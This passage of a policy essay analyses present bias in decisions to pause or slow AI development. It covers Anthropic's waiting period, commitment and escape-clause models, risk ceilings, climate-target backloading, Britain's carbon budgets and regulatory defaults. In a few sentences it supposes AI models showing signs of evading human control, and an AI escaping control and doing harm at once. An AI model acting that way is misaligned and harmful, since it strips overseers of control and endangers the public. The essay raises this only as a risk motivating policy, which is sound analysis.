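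The estimates are very uncertain. Those for the longer period assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Those for the shorter one assume that it stays in place as AI takes over AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They explain that the delays are limited because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back.

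These delays are short compared with the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped slowing down would provide, but longer relative to the time that may be left. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all the forecasters thought AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called the 14-day period an experiment and said it might grow longer. This is a reasonable way to start something that no one has practised, and Lifland, who wants a longer period, also sees value in the practice. If Anthropic mainly wants to learn from a trial, it should be able to say what it is measuring, when it will review the results, and which results would lead it to extend the wait.

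Competition is another explanation. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that Amodei wants the longer wait but will not adopt it without guarantees that OpenAI and others will too. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should slow down regardless. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) also attributes the gap to competition, and to pressure from investors in Anthropic, whose shares had traded publicly for less than two weeks. Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If competition explains the gap, Anthropic should support a legal minimum of 60 days and lengthen its own wait once such a minimum binds its main rivals.

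A partially naive company would also start with a short wait and sincerely expect to extend it, but would find the extension too expensive each time a new model was ready. The wording Häggström quotes sets no penalty for shortening the wait or leaving it at 14 days, so only embarrassment would hold the company to a longer one. A company that knew its own bias well might choose 14 days for the better reason that it expected to keep a short promise and break a long one. Kaur's data-entry workers set cautious targets and nearly always met them.

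Another of Anthropic's decisions counts against a strong present bias. The company postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, accepting an immediate loss instead of promising to accept one later. Constantin reports that no safety incident had forced the delay. Lifland estimates from a model that the delay will set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. That estimate covers only the delay's benefit, and the loss to Anthropic could still be large.

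Later waiting periods alone will not show whether competition or naivete is responsible, since both would explain why Anthropic kept its wait at 14 days if rivals did not slow down. Augenblick and Rabin's method would be more informative. Anthropic could record how long it expects to wait after each of its next few frontier models, both if its rivals adopt a similar wait and if they do not, and its embedded evaluators could compare those predictions with what it does. If it repeatedly waited less than it had predicted, even though its rivals behaved as expected and no new evidence had weakened the case for waiting, its β̂ would probably be too high.

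## When binding commitment is worth its cost

A law that forces a government to pause at a capability threshold prevents officials from putting the pause off, but it also makes them pause if the threshold turns out to be harmless. It keeps later officials from acting on what they have learned since the law was passed. Whether the law is worthwhile depends on how likely a needless pause is and how often officials would choose badly without it.

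### A pause that may prove unnecessary

Suppose a pause still brings an immediate loss of 10, but its benefit now depends on the threshold. The benefit arrives one period later and is 14 if the threshold is dangerous or 2 if it is harmless. Officials learn whether the threshold is dangerous when they reach it, and before then they put the probability of danger at q. These numbers are again invented, with β = 0.7 and δ = 1.

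Under discretion, the government never pauses. Even at a dangerous threshold it values the benefit at 0.7 × 14 = 9.8, slightly less than the cost of 10. A law that requires a pause whatever officials learn has a long-run value of

14q + 2(1 − q) − 10 = 12q − 8

The law is therefore worth having if q is above two thirds. When q is 0.9, the law is worth 2.8. Pausing only at dangerous thresholds would be worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. The law is worth 0.8 less because it also requires pauses at thresholds that aren't dangerous.

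If the benefit of pausing at a dangerous threshold is instead 20, the government values it at 14 and pauses without any law. It still rightly refuses to pause at a harmless threshold, so the law would only add needless pauses.

| Benefit if dangerous (q = 0.9) | Discretion | Unconditional pause | Pausing only when dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 9 | 8.2 | 9 |

The law does worse than discretion in the second row only because officials learn that a threshold is harmless before deciding whether to pause. If their tests were uninformative, they would value the average benefit of 18.2 at about 12.7 and always pause, just as the law requires. Anthropic found its own tests slow and ambiguous, so discretion may be worth less in practice than in the example.

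As in the previous section, present bias can also stop a worthwhile law from passing. One period before the threshold, the planner values the law in the first row at 0.7 × 2.8 = 1.96, so it refuses if passing the law takes political effort valued at 2.5 today. If the same effort were due next period instead, the planner would accept, because 0.7 × (2.8 − 2.5) = 0.21, which is positive. Supporters of a binding pause might therefore do better to delay its burdens, for instance by passing the law now and charging for inspections later.

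### Which decisions a commitment corrects

Commitment corrects a deferral only if the benefit of the pause is greater than its cost, C, but less than C/β. In the example, that range is 10 to about 14.3. Below it the pause is not worth its cost, and above it the government pauses anyway.

Commitment can add little even when the average danger is large, if most of that average comes from cases in which the government would pause anyway. Suppose pausing costs 10 and its benefit is 2 with a probability of 20 per cent, 14 with a probability of 50 per cent, and 100 with a probability of 30 per cent. The average benefit is 37.4, nearly four times the cost. But without a binding law, the government already pauses when the benefit is 100. The law therefore gains 0.5 × (14 − 10) = 2 by forcing a pause when the benefit is 14 and loses 0.2 × (10 − 2) = 1.6 by forcing one when the benefit is 2, for a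 net gain over discretion of only 0.4.

For commitment to be worthwhile, the pauses it forces must also be fairly likely to be needed. Forcing a pause that the government would wrongly refuse gains at most 4.29, while forcing a needless one can lose up to 10. If pausing at a harmless threshold brings no benefit, an unconditional law beats discretion only if more than 70 per cent of the thresholds at which the government would refuse to pause are dangerous. This minimum share always equals β, so a government with a β of 0.9 would need to be more than 90 per cent sure that such a threshold was dangerous. The minimum is higher for a mildly biased government because it makes only small mistakes under discretion.

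These limits apply to a single decision. When a naive planner can always wait for the next threshold, its small mistakes add up. In the earlier endless-delay example, the planner loses 30 over thirty thresholds but would lose only 10 by pausing at the first, so a law that forced that pause would leave it 20 better off. A law may also be useful when benefits exceed C/β, for reasons unrelated to present bias, such as discouraging companies from building data centres for forbidden models.

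### Leaving some choices open

A law can remove some options and leave others open. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) works out which options a present-biased person should remove in advance and which they should keep.

In their model, a person divides a fixed sum between spending c now and saving k for later. Just before choosing, the person learns how badly they need the money now. This need, written θ (theta), is something that nobody else can check. If U is the satisfaction from spending and W the satisfaction from savings, the person on the day maximises

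θU(c) + βW(k)

The earlier self wants to maximise θU(c) + W(k). Both selves agree that a greater need justifies more spending, but at any level of need the later self wants to spend more than the earlier one thinks right. If outsiders could verify the need, a contract could set the right amount for each level of need. Since they can't, the earlier self can only limit the options and let the later self choose among them.

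Amador and colleagues found that the best set of options always includes a minimum level of savings. A biased person with a need of θ chooses as an unbiased person with a need of θ/β would. With a β of 0.7, someone whose need is 1.2 behaves as if it were 1.71. If real needs never exceed 1.5, no real need could justify that choice, so allowing that much spending would only accommodate the bias. The best minimum is somewhat stricter than this, so it also restricts some people whose choices a real need could explain.

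Requiring a minimum level of saving and leaving people free to choose above it is the best arrangement if larger spending needs do not become less likely too quickly. Over the range where people still choose freely, the probability density must fall by no more than (2 − β)/(1 − β) per cent for each 1 per cent rise in need, or about 4.3 per cent when β is 0.7. Evenly spread needs meet this condition, and almost any distribution does if the bias is mild. Where the condition fails, removing some of the middle options can help if enough of the people who would have chosen them move to the next option with more saving rather than the next one with less.

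The same mathematics applies to a government that is biased towards public spending and knows more than its citizens about how useful the spending is. The citizens' best rule includes a spending cap. The equivalent for AI would be a speed limit, which would let officials slow development as much as they liked but not let it exceed a fixed rate. Suppose the true value of speed is equally likely to fall anywhere between half and one and a half times its average. The formulas of Amador and colleagues imply that the best limit would bind 27 per cent of the time with a β of 0.9, 69 per cent of the time with a β of 0.7, and always with a β of 0.5. This analysis suits pacing better than a pause, because officials can vary speed by degrees.

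Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, showed that the best arrangement can require deliberate waste, which economists call money burning, even when there are only two possible needs. Amador and colleagues had also claimed that it never does in that case. A penalty that benefits nobody is one form of such waste, and it works well in the pause example. When the benefit at a dangerous threshold is 14, the government values pausing on the day at −0.2 if the threshold is dangerous and −8.6 if it is harmless. A penalty of 1 for not pausing is enough to make it pause at the dangerous threshold but not at the harmless one. At a q of 0.9 this is worth 3.6 − 0.1 = 3.5, compared with 2.8 for the unconditional pause. But the penalty has to fit the bias. With a β of 0.5, the government would value pausing at a dangerous threshold at −3, so it would accept the penalty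 instead. A government that misjudged its own bias could easily set the penalty too low.

### When one threshold predicts the next

An earlier version of Amador and colleagues' paper extended the minimum-savings result to many periods, but only for needs that vary independently from one period to the next. AI thresholds are unlikely to be independent, because if one model shows signs of evading human control, its successor probably will too.

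Halac and Yared (2014), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Persistent Shocks*, studied this problem for a government that is biased towards spending and privately learns each period whether its need to spend is high or low. They compared a permanent rule with one that each government sets for the coming period, just before it learns its need. If needs are independent over time, the two rules are the same. If needs persist, the permanent rule does better, but later governments would want to change it.

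The permanent rule does better because it can use the next period's limits to discourage false claims now. A government with a low need is tempted to claim a high one so that it can spend more. After a claim of high need, the rule allows the extra spending but makes the next period's limits too loose. A government whose need is really low expects it to stay low, so loose limits would harm it more than a government whose need is really high. After a report of low need, strict limits return.

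For AI, this would mean letting a government exceed a speed limit if it declared the current threshold harmless, then loosening the limit at the next threshold by more than is wise. Officials who privately knew of a danger would expect it to persist, so they would have the most to lose by making that declaration. But the later loosening, which serves as the punishment, is itself a period of poor control. In Halac and Yared's model, repeated high needs can eventually force the government to take on as much debt as it can ever repay. In AI, a single period of loose limits could allow a catastrophe. A government would also have to carry out the punishment after it had served its purpose, and the next government would have good reason to cancel it.

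### Escape clauses

Another way to avoid needless pauses is to let officials prove that a pause is unnecessary. In *Commitment versus flexibility with costly verification*, Halac and Yared (2020) modelled a rule-writer and a better-informed decision-maker who is biased towards higher actions. The rule-writer can pay to check the decision-maker's information. If checking is cheap enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The decision-maker may choose any action below the threshold, or ask for a check and then take whatever action the evidence supports.

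Halac and Yared found that if checking is more expensive, the best rule may require it only for intermediate actions and allow some higher ones without a check. It would be hard to accept such a rule for AI, because the fastest development would then proceed unchecked.

In the pause example, suppose the law requires a pause unless an inspection, which costs the government 1, shows that the threshold is harmless. At a harmless threshold, the government asks for the inspection and avoids the pause. At a dangerous one, it doesn't ask, because it would pay for the inspection and still have to pause. With a q of 0.9 and a benefit of 14 at a dangerous threshold, this law is worth 3.5, as much as the well-chosen penalty. Unlike the penalty, it works just as well if the bias is stronger than expected. It is worth having whenever q is above 0.2, whereas the unconditional pause is worth having only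 when q is above two thirds.

Governments already use a similar arrangement in trade. Beshkar and Bond (2017), in *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, describe how World Trade Organization members may set tariffs freely below a negotiated cap but must verify that their circumstances justify exceeding it. An AI version would need tests that can distinguish harmless thresholds from dangerous ones, and an inspector that ministers could not overrule. If the inspector wrongly cleared a dangerous threshold, the escape clause would let the government skip a needed pause, which is what the law was meant to prevent.

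### Committing before anyone knows how well safety research works

The benefit of a slowdown depends partly on how much researchers can reduce the danger in the extra time, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks what a regulator can promise before that is known.

In Gan's model, an AI developer divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models and safety research. The regulator makes two promises. A risk ceiling limits the hazard, the monthly chance of irreversibly losing control of AI if it has not already been lost. A development deadline requires each level of capability to arrive at most 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a longer delay could let a rival take the lead.

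The scenario begins with AI that can fully automate software engineering and ends with AI that beats the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Gan takes the main inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which this progression takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Without any safety research, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it about 5.8 times. At the productivity Gan fitted to the example, this would take at least 17.2 months, even with all the computing power. The deadline allows 30 months. If safety research has less than about 57 per cent (17.2/30) of the fitted productivity, no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

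Meeting this requirement does not guarantee success, because the developer needs some of its computing power to build stronger models. Gan proposes a policy under which the developer devotes all of its computing power to safety research for a year, then follows the full-speed path a year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so following the path takes an eighth of the total instead of half, leaving the rest available for safety research.

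This policy fulfils both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. At 0.69, the risk of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent in the full-speed scenario. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years. They lose all of the value in the first two years because they receive nothing until month 30. If development at full speed took 36 months instead of 18, the five-year loss would be 43 per cent.

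Gan stresses that the scenario's numbers are judgements, "not estimates". Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 per cent, far below the scenario's 75 per cent. A lower risk would not change the productivity requirements of 0.57 and 0.69, because Gan would lower the ceiling in proportion. But the requirements depend on early safety research continuing to protect later models. If half of the knowledge from that research became useless as models improved, the proposed policy would need a higher productivity than the fitted value.

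Gan's regulator discounts services at a constant 3 per cent a year, so it has no present bias, and the developer follows the rule once the regulator has set it. A present-biased regulator would find this policy especially hard to keep, because customers lose their services immediately while most of the danger the policy prevents is far off, with three quarters of the full-speed hazard falling in the last three months. The 13 per cent is therefore the loss from keeping the commitment, and the model does not cover whether a government would keep it.

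The kind of commitment also determines whether the delay or the danger grows if safety research is less productive than expected. With a ceiling on danger, the delay grows. In the scenario, the rule that slows development to stay under the ceiling delays it by 25 months instead of 12 if research productivity is half the fitted value. Fixed shares of computing power keep development on schedule but allow more danger. If safety research achieved nothing, one such rule would raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people would be exposed to dangerous models for longer before development finished.

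Good evidence can greatly reduce the services customers lose under a commitment. If the regulator could rule out safety research being less productive than the fitted value, customers would lose 4.1 per cent of five-year services under the least restrictive policy of this type, instead of 13. The regulator therefore has reason to measure that productivity before choosing a rule, but not necessarily to delay the rule for long. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) found that, among the rules tested, committing to fixed shares before knowing how safety research works is usually only slightly worse than choosing them afterwards, unless safety research also makes the models more capable.

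### Speed limits that change with the evidence

A regulator that expects to learn more can also set a limit and revise it as evidence arrives. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) extend their earlier work on hard limits to a company that learns about a technology's dangers by scaling it up and by waiting. Scaling up is risky because it is irreversible, and waiting delays the benefits.

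The recommended policy is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may scale up the technology in each period and changes as the regulator learns. The regulator sets the limit by working out how fast it would scale up if it controlled the technology and had only its own information. As in the earlier work, the company may go slower without penalty, because the regulator would probably share the company's reasons for caution.

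Koh and Sanguanmoo proved that this limit gives the best guaranteed result, whatever the company learns and however much less cautious it is. If the technology can take only a finite number of levels, it is also the only rule with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon. The regulator therefore needs no binding commitment to keep it. The result still holds if slower progress gives researchers time to make the technology safer, as long as the regulator accounts for this when setting the limit.

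But this regulator also discounts the future at a constant rate. Koh and Sanguanmoo use β for the ordinary discount factor, which beta-delta models call δ. A present-biased regulator could raise the limit at every review without learning anything new, because the gain from faster development is immediate and the harm comes later.

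## Climate targets set for later and deferred again

Governments have been setting and revising climate targets for more than thirty years, the longest record of a precaution that, like an AI pause, requires sacrifices now for benefits later.

### Small cuts soon, large cuts later

Governments usually backload their climate targets, promising modest cuts soon and drastic ones in later decades. Each year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares countries' pledges with the cuts needed to meet the 2015 Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and as close as possible to 1.5°C. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that global emissions in 2025 were about the same as in 2024, at 58.4 billion tonnes. UNEP now considers it inevitable that warming will temporarily exceed 1.5°C. The following figures come from UNEP's latest summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions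 Gap Report* (2026).

| Cut relative to 2025 | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pledges, if countries keep them | 5–8% | 11–15% | not given |
| Needed to stay below 2°C | 11% | 24% | 37% |
| Needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 | 18% | 45% | 69% |

According to IIASA's *New UN report lays out emissions cuts needed for return to 1.5°C* (2026), current policies could lead to 2.8°C of warming this century, and keeping the pledges would reduce that to 2.6°C. Also meeting net-zero targets, which mostly fall around the middle of the century, would limit it to 2.1°C. Most of the reduction, 0.5°C of the 0.7°C, therefore depends on the targets with the latest deadlines.

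Suppose the world cut emissions by 13 per cent by 2035, the middle of the pledged range, and then reached net zero in 2050. Annual cuts would rise from 1.3 per cent of 2025 emissions in the first decade to 5.8 per cent in the next fifteen years.

### What each year of delay adds

Carbon dioxide accumulates, so a limit on warming is roughly a limit on total emissions, called a carbon budget. The world now emits about 40 billion tonnes of it a year, or 200 billion every five years. UNEP estimates that each 200 billion tonnes raises peak warming by about 0.1°C.

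Suppose the remaining budget is 800 billion tonnes, a figure chosen for simplicity. If emissions fall in a straight line from 40 billion tonnes a year to zero over T years, they total 40 × T/2 billion tonnes, which equals 800 billion when T is 40. Each year of delay uses up 40 billion tonnes, which shortens the time for the decline by two years.

| Years of delay | Budget left (billion tonnes) | Years to reach zero | Cut required each year (billion tonnes) |
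|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 40 | 1 |
| 5 | 600 | 30 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 400 | 20 | 2 |
| 15 | 200 | 10 | 4 |

The first five years of delay increase the required yearly cut by a third, and the last five double it. After twenty years the carbon budget is used up, and the government can only accept more warming or remove carbon dioxide from the air.

UNEP's benchmarks have moved in this way. Its earlier pathway, which started in 2019, required cuts averaging 5 per cent a year and would have kept peak warming to at most 1.6°C. The new one requires 5.7 per cent a year from 2025 to 2035, and warming would still peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C. Anne Olhoff, one of the report's authors, said that the world had "spent decades postponing cuts to emissions" (quoted in Shah, 2026, *Five Facts You Need To Know From The U.N.'s Major Emissions Gap*).

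### What a present-biased regulator would do

Delay alone does not establish present bias, but economists have worked out what a present-biased climate regulator would do. *Global Warming and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Karp 2004) models climate regulators as a series of sophisticated planners with beta-delta preferences, each of whom controls emissions for a decade. About 92 per cent of the carbon stock in one decade remains in the next. The current regulator bears the burden of cutting emissions, and damage rises with the stock that later regulators inherit.

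The results below are for the simplest equilibrium, in which emissions depend linearly on the stock. Reductions are relative to a world without regulation.

| Planner | Emissions cut in first decade | Reduction in carbon stock after a century |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias, discounting at 1% a year | 25.1% | 18.4% |
| β of 0.82, then 1% a year | 20.8% | 15.6% |
| β of 0.67, then 1% a year | 17.4% | 13.2% |
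| No present bias, discounting at 3% a year | 9.8% | 8.8% |

A β close to the 0.7 used in the pause example removes about a third of the first decade's cuts. Raising the constant discount rate from 1 to 3 per cent removes more than half. In this model, present bias therefore weakens climate policy but does not come close to stopping it.

Karp also compares these regulators with one who could bind all its successors. That regulator would emit more at first but eventually bring the carbon stock lower, because it could count on later cuts to limit the damage from its own emissions. A present-biased regulator would therefore like to impose a backloaded plan, but each successor would prefer its own backloaded plan, starting from its own decade.

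Reyer Gerlagh and Matti Liski's *Consistent Climate Policies* put beta-delta planners into a model of the whole economy, in which people also save and invest. In *Carbon taxes and climate commitment with non-constant time preference*, Iverson and Karp (2017) extended that model to other patterns of declining discount rates. They explain that it can account for people who save no more than real households do but accept substantial burdens to prevent damage centuries away. A model with a constant discount rate can match only one of these behaviours.

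In the model's equilibrium, the carbon tax is a constant share of output. Iverson and Karp's formula implies that, with beta-delta discounting, the tax counts each future loss at its ordinary discounted value multiplied by

β/(1 − αδ(1 − β))

where α is the share of output that goes to owners of capital. With a β of 0.7, a δ of 0.9 per decade and an α of 0.3, this comes to about 0.76. It is higher than β because people save part of any extra output today, and beta marks down what those savings later provide. Future output loses less of its value by comparison, because beta marks down everything it provides by the same proportion.

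A planner who could bind its successors would set the same tax in the first decade, but would count future losses in full when setting every later tax, giving them about 31 per cent more weight. Without that power, each successor multiplies future losses by 0.76 again, so the promised increase is always a decade away. A naive planner also sets the same tax today, so nobody could tell from current policy whether a planner is naive.

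### How much commitment would be worth

Iverson and Karp estimate the value of a binding plan for a planner whose discount rate falls gradually over centuries, from near 3 per cent a year towards 0.1 per cent. Without commitment, emissions in their simpler model stay at about a third of current levels. With permanent commitment, emissions start at that level and eventually fall by a further two thirds.

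Permanent commitment would be worth about $16 trillion to the first generation, or 2.3 per cent of the world's output during its decade, compared with 13.3 per cent for having any climate policy at all. A commitment of only a few decades is worth almost nothing, and the value reaches 1 per cent of output only when the commitment lasts 160 years. Generations further apart disagree more about how much to cut emissions, so a short commitment settles only the mildest disagreements. Iverson and Karp conclude that seeking a commitment device is probably futile, because a short one achieves little and nobody could enforce a long one.

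They also studied damages that rise steeply with the amount of carbon in the air. In that case, later generations cut emissions less if they inherit a cleaner atmosphere, and the current generation cuts less because it expects this. Under one common assumption about how people value consumption, the initial tax would be almost three times as high if later emissions were fixed.

Li, Wong and Zhao (2026) support Karp's finding that the long-run discount rate matters more than present bias. *Mitigating Climate Risk in a Present-Biased World* models households whose bias affects both saving and climate policy. In their model, the best carbon tax barely changes with the severity of the bias, but small changes in the long-run rate alter it drastically. They also find that commitment makes people worse off if they strongly dislike swings in consumption, because it limits their ability to adjust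 to climate shocks.

These models have a single planner for the whole world and leave out rivalry between countries. By UNEP's figures, pledges for 2035 cover a third or less of the cuts needed to return to 1.5°C. If the models are even roughly right about present bias, present bias cannot account for most of that gap.

### Giving successors cheaper options

A government that cannot bind its successors can still change what they will want to do. Bård Harstad's *Technology and Time Inconsistency* (2020) studies a series of decision-makers who invest in technology partly to influence their successors. Each controls only current decisions, so it favours technologies that will lead later decision-makers to invest more.

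Suppose, as in the pause example, that a deep cut in emissions costs 10 immediately and brings a benefit of 12 later, so a successor with a β of 0.7 refuses to make it. If research today lowers the cost to 8, the successor values the cut at 8.4 − 8 = +0.4 and makes it. Today's government values that outcome at 0.7 × (12 − 8) = 2.8, so it would spend up to 2.8 on the research. If it could force the successor to act anyway, the research would only save 2 later, and it would spend at most half as much, 0.7 × 2 = 1.4.

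However, research that lowered the cost only to 9 would achieve nothing, because the successor would still refuse. The choice of technology can also depend on how people discount. Iverson and Karp quote a 2016 draft by Harstad in which "upstream" technologies, those used to develop others, should receive larger subsidies under gradually declining discount rates but not under beta-delta discounting.

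Clean energy is the most successful part of the climate record. IIASA reports that renewable electricity capacity has grown three times faster than people expected when countries adopted the Paris Agreement. This growth suggests that a cheaper alternative can remain in use after the politicians who subsidised it leave office. It does not show that those politicians were trying to influence later governments, because governments subsidised solar and wind power for many reasons, including jobs and energy security.

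### Other reasons to wait

Falling costs can also make backloading sensible. If a cut costs 10 today but will cost 7 next period, and waiting adds a loss of 1, a planner with a β of 1 compares 10 with 8 and waits. Such a planner should act sooner when costs fall faster than it expected and the remaining savings from waiting are small. Solar and wind have outpaced the most optimistic forecasts, yet emissions grew an average of 0.8 per cent a year over the past decade. That counts against efficient waiting as a full explanation, although other technologies, such as large-scale carbon removal, have made less progress and may justify waiting longer.

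Free-riding is the stronger rival explanation. Harstad sets out a simple model in which a country gains a benefit *a* from each unit of effort anywhere in the world, and each further unit of its own effort costs more than the last. Acting alone, a country does best to supply *a* units, less any difference in its local costs. If *n* countries sought the best result for all of them, each would supply *na* units. With 100 identical countries, each does 1 per cent of what would be best for the group, even if it is perfectly patient. Free-riding also explains broken promises, because a country still does best to return to its lower effort even when others are about to keep theirs.

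Free-riding does not explain why a country would sincerely want to do more later than now, since its share of the benefit is equally small at both dates. It also does not explain why countries neglect precautions that mostly protect themselves, such as the disaster preparation that American voters did not reward in Healy and Malhotra's study.

The best evidence for something like present bias would be a government that binds its successors without requiring other countries to do the same, which a pure free-rider has no reason to do. Britain did this in 2008, although it also hoped others would follow its example.

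### Britain's carbon budgets

The Climate Change Act 2008 originally required Britain to cut emissions by 80 per cent from 1990 levels by 2050, and Parliament raised the target to net zero in 2019. To keep governments from delaying most of the cuts until the end, the Act also requires ministers to set a legal limit on emissions for each five-year period, about twelve years ahead. An independent Climate Change Committee advises on each limit and reports to Parliament every year on progress. Ministers must respond to these reports and give reasons if they set a different limit from the one the committee recommended.

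Britain met its first three carbon budgets, which covered 2008 to 2022, and emitted about 15 per cent less than the third budget allowed. Much of the fall in emissions came from closing coal power stations, and the financial crisis and the pandemic also lowered emissions. These budgets were therefore not a severe test of whether a government would keep an expensive promise.

UK ministers may loosen a carbon budget only if circumstances have changed significantly since they set it, and only after consulting the Climate Change Committee. This rule addresses the main difficulty in diagnosing a preference reversal, which is telling whether circumstances have changed or only preferences have. The government agreed to the fourth budget in 2011 on condition that it could review it in 2014. The committee advised that nothing had changed enough to justify a looser limit, and ministers kept the budget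 as it was.

Governments have had more freedom with the policies needed to meet the budgets. In September 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, postponed a ban on new petrol and diesel cars from 2030 to 2035, while insisting that Britain would still reach net zero by 2050. The Labour government later restored the 2030 date. The Act did not prevent the postponement, but the committee could tell Parliament how the delay affected the later budgets.

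The High Court has twice made the government rewrite its net-zero plan. In 2022 it found the net-zero strategy unlawful, partly because the government had not told Parliament that the policies it could quantify would deliver only 95 per cent of the cuts needed for the sixth carbon budget. In 2024 it rejected the replacement plan, partly because the minister had assumed that every policy would succeed in full. No minister faced a penalty, and a later Parliament can repeal the Climate Change Act, as the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised in October 2025 to do.

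### How far the comparison with AI goes

Climate change unfolds over decades, so a government that misses one carbon budget has time to correct course, but AI thresholds may be only months apart. Iverson and Karp's pessimism about short commitments may not apply to AI, because it depends on disagreements that grow over centuries. In the pause example, the whole disagreement appears at the next threshold, so a commitment lasting a year or two could be enough.

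AI also has fewer important actors than climate policy. UNEP counts 63 countries whose emissions fell over the past decade and 124 whose emissions rose. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, train the most capable AI models. Free-riding is easier to overcome with fewer participants, but each has more to gain by defecting if being first brings a lasting advantage.

AI is harder to measure than emissions. UNEP's estimate of global emissions has a margin of error of about 9 per cent, but everyone agrees on what a tonne of carbon dioxide is. An AI law modelled on Britain's would need an equally clear unit. Anthropic could not establish whether some of its models had crossed the company's own thresholds, so a committee judging AI developers might have no firm figure to report to Parliament.

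Some of the harm from delaying climate policy can also be reversed. UNEP's pathway back to 1.5°C relies on removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, which may be impossible at that scale, and some damage to ice sheets and coral would be permanent. Still, each year of current emissions adds only about 0.02°C to peak warming, and a naive planner can ignore such small, steady losses indefinitely. An AI system that escaped human control could do most of its harm at once, and there may be no equivalent of carbon removal to reverse it.

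## Agencies and laws as commitment devices

A government that expects to put off a pause can write the pause into law or hand the decision to an agency. In the original example, where a pause costs 10 now and brings 12 later, officials with a β of 0.7 prefer deferral by 1.6 when the pause is due. A commitment device therefore works only if getting around it costs those officials more than 1.6 then. If the cost reaches them a period later, it must be above about 2.3, because they discount it by β too. Fines on AI developers don't count towards either figure, since they punish companies for breaking a rule, not officials for failing to apply it.

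### What each device binds

| Device | What it binds | Who can undo it | How fast | What undoing it costs officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated duty in a statute | Companies, from a fixed date | The legislature | Usually months | A public vote |
| Statutory trigger | Companies, once a measured event occurs | The legislature, or whoever does the measuring | Months, or at once | A public vote, or very little |
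| Regulator with power to stop a model | Nobody until it acts | The regulator, by waiting | At once | Very little |
| Approval before release | Developers, from the start | The regulator, by approving | As long as a review takes | Blame if the model does harm |
| Outside evaluators inside companies | What companies can conceal | The company, or the legislature if a law requires them | At once, or months | Embarrassment, or a public vote |

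When a law sets the date a duty begins, officials can't defer it by doing nothing, because companies must comply unless lawmakers vote to change the date. If an amendment takes one full period, officials who wanted to escape the pause would have to start while its cost was still in the future, when they value the pause at +1.4 and don't want to escape it. By the time they change their minds, they can't amend the law before the pause begins. This protection disappears if lawmakers can attach a postponement to a bill that is already close to passing. The European Commission proposed postponing the EU's high-risk AI duties more than eight months before they were due, so the nearness of the deadline was probably not its main reason.

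A statutory trigger can follow the technology more closely than a date can, but it gives power to whoever decides whether it has been met. The simplest triggers use quantities that developers can count. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and the July text let officials raise the threshold but not lower it, as *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office* points out. Officials under pressure could therefore release companies from the law by raising the threshold, and lowering it again would take an act of Congress.

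A better trigger would track what AI systems can do. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, monitor how far AI systems research and develop their successors without human help. A law that imposed a slowdown at a given level of self-improvement would need such measurements, though monitoring alone doesn't slow anyone down.

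Evaluators inside companies also do not change the pace of development. They make it harder for a company to hide a dangerous result and for officials to claim they were not told. That helps most when officials would act on clear evidence. But a present-biased government that already knows a pause would bring a benefit of 12 and a loss of 10 will still defer it.

### What happens when nobody acts

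A regulator's power to stop a model has no effect unless the regulator uses it. If release is legal unless the government intervenes, a regulator that hesitates allows the release. Requiring developers to get approval first means the same hesitation keeps the model off the market.

Changing the default matters partly because it changes who bears the immediate loss. Officials who order a halt are visibly responsible for the whole loss of 10 and hear about it that week. While an application is pending, the developer bears the loss first. If officials feel less than 84 per cent of it, they prefer to leave the model where it is, because they value the later benefit at 8.4.

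The effort of deciding matters too. Suppose officials do feel the full 10, but any formal decision also puts a burden of 2 on them, from gathering evidence, legal work and personal exposure.

| Rule | Action officials could take | Value to them on the day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release allowed unless government acts | Order a halt | 8.4 − 10 − 2 = −3.6 | Developer releases the model |
| Approval needed first | Approve the release | 10 − 8.4 − 2 = −0.4 | Model stays unreleased |

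If the decision took no effort and officials felt the whole loss from a halt, the default would make no difference. They would refuse to order a halt under the first rule and grant approval under the second, gaining 1.6 either way. Developers know this, so a company waiting for approval will try to make officials feel its loss.

Approval rules can also hold back harmless models. If a pause would bring a benefit of only 2, approving the release is worth 10 − 1.4 − 2 = +6.6, so officials prefer approving now to refusing altogether. But by the earlier condition for endless delay, a naive regulator will keep putting off the paperwork if each week's wait lowers its payoff by less than about 0.86.

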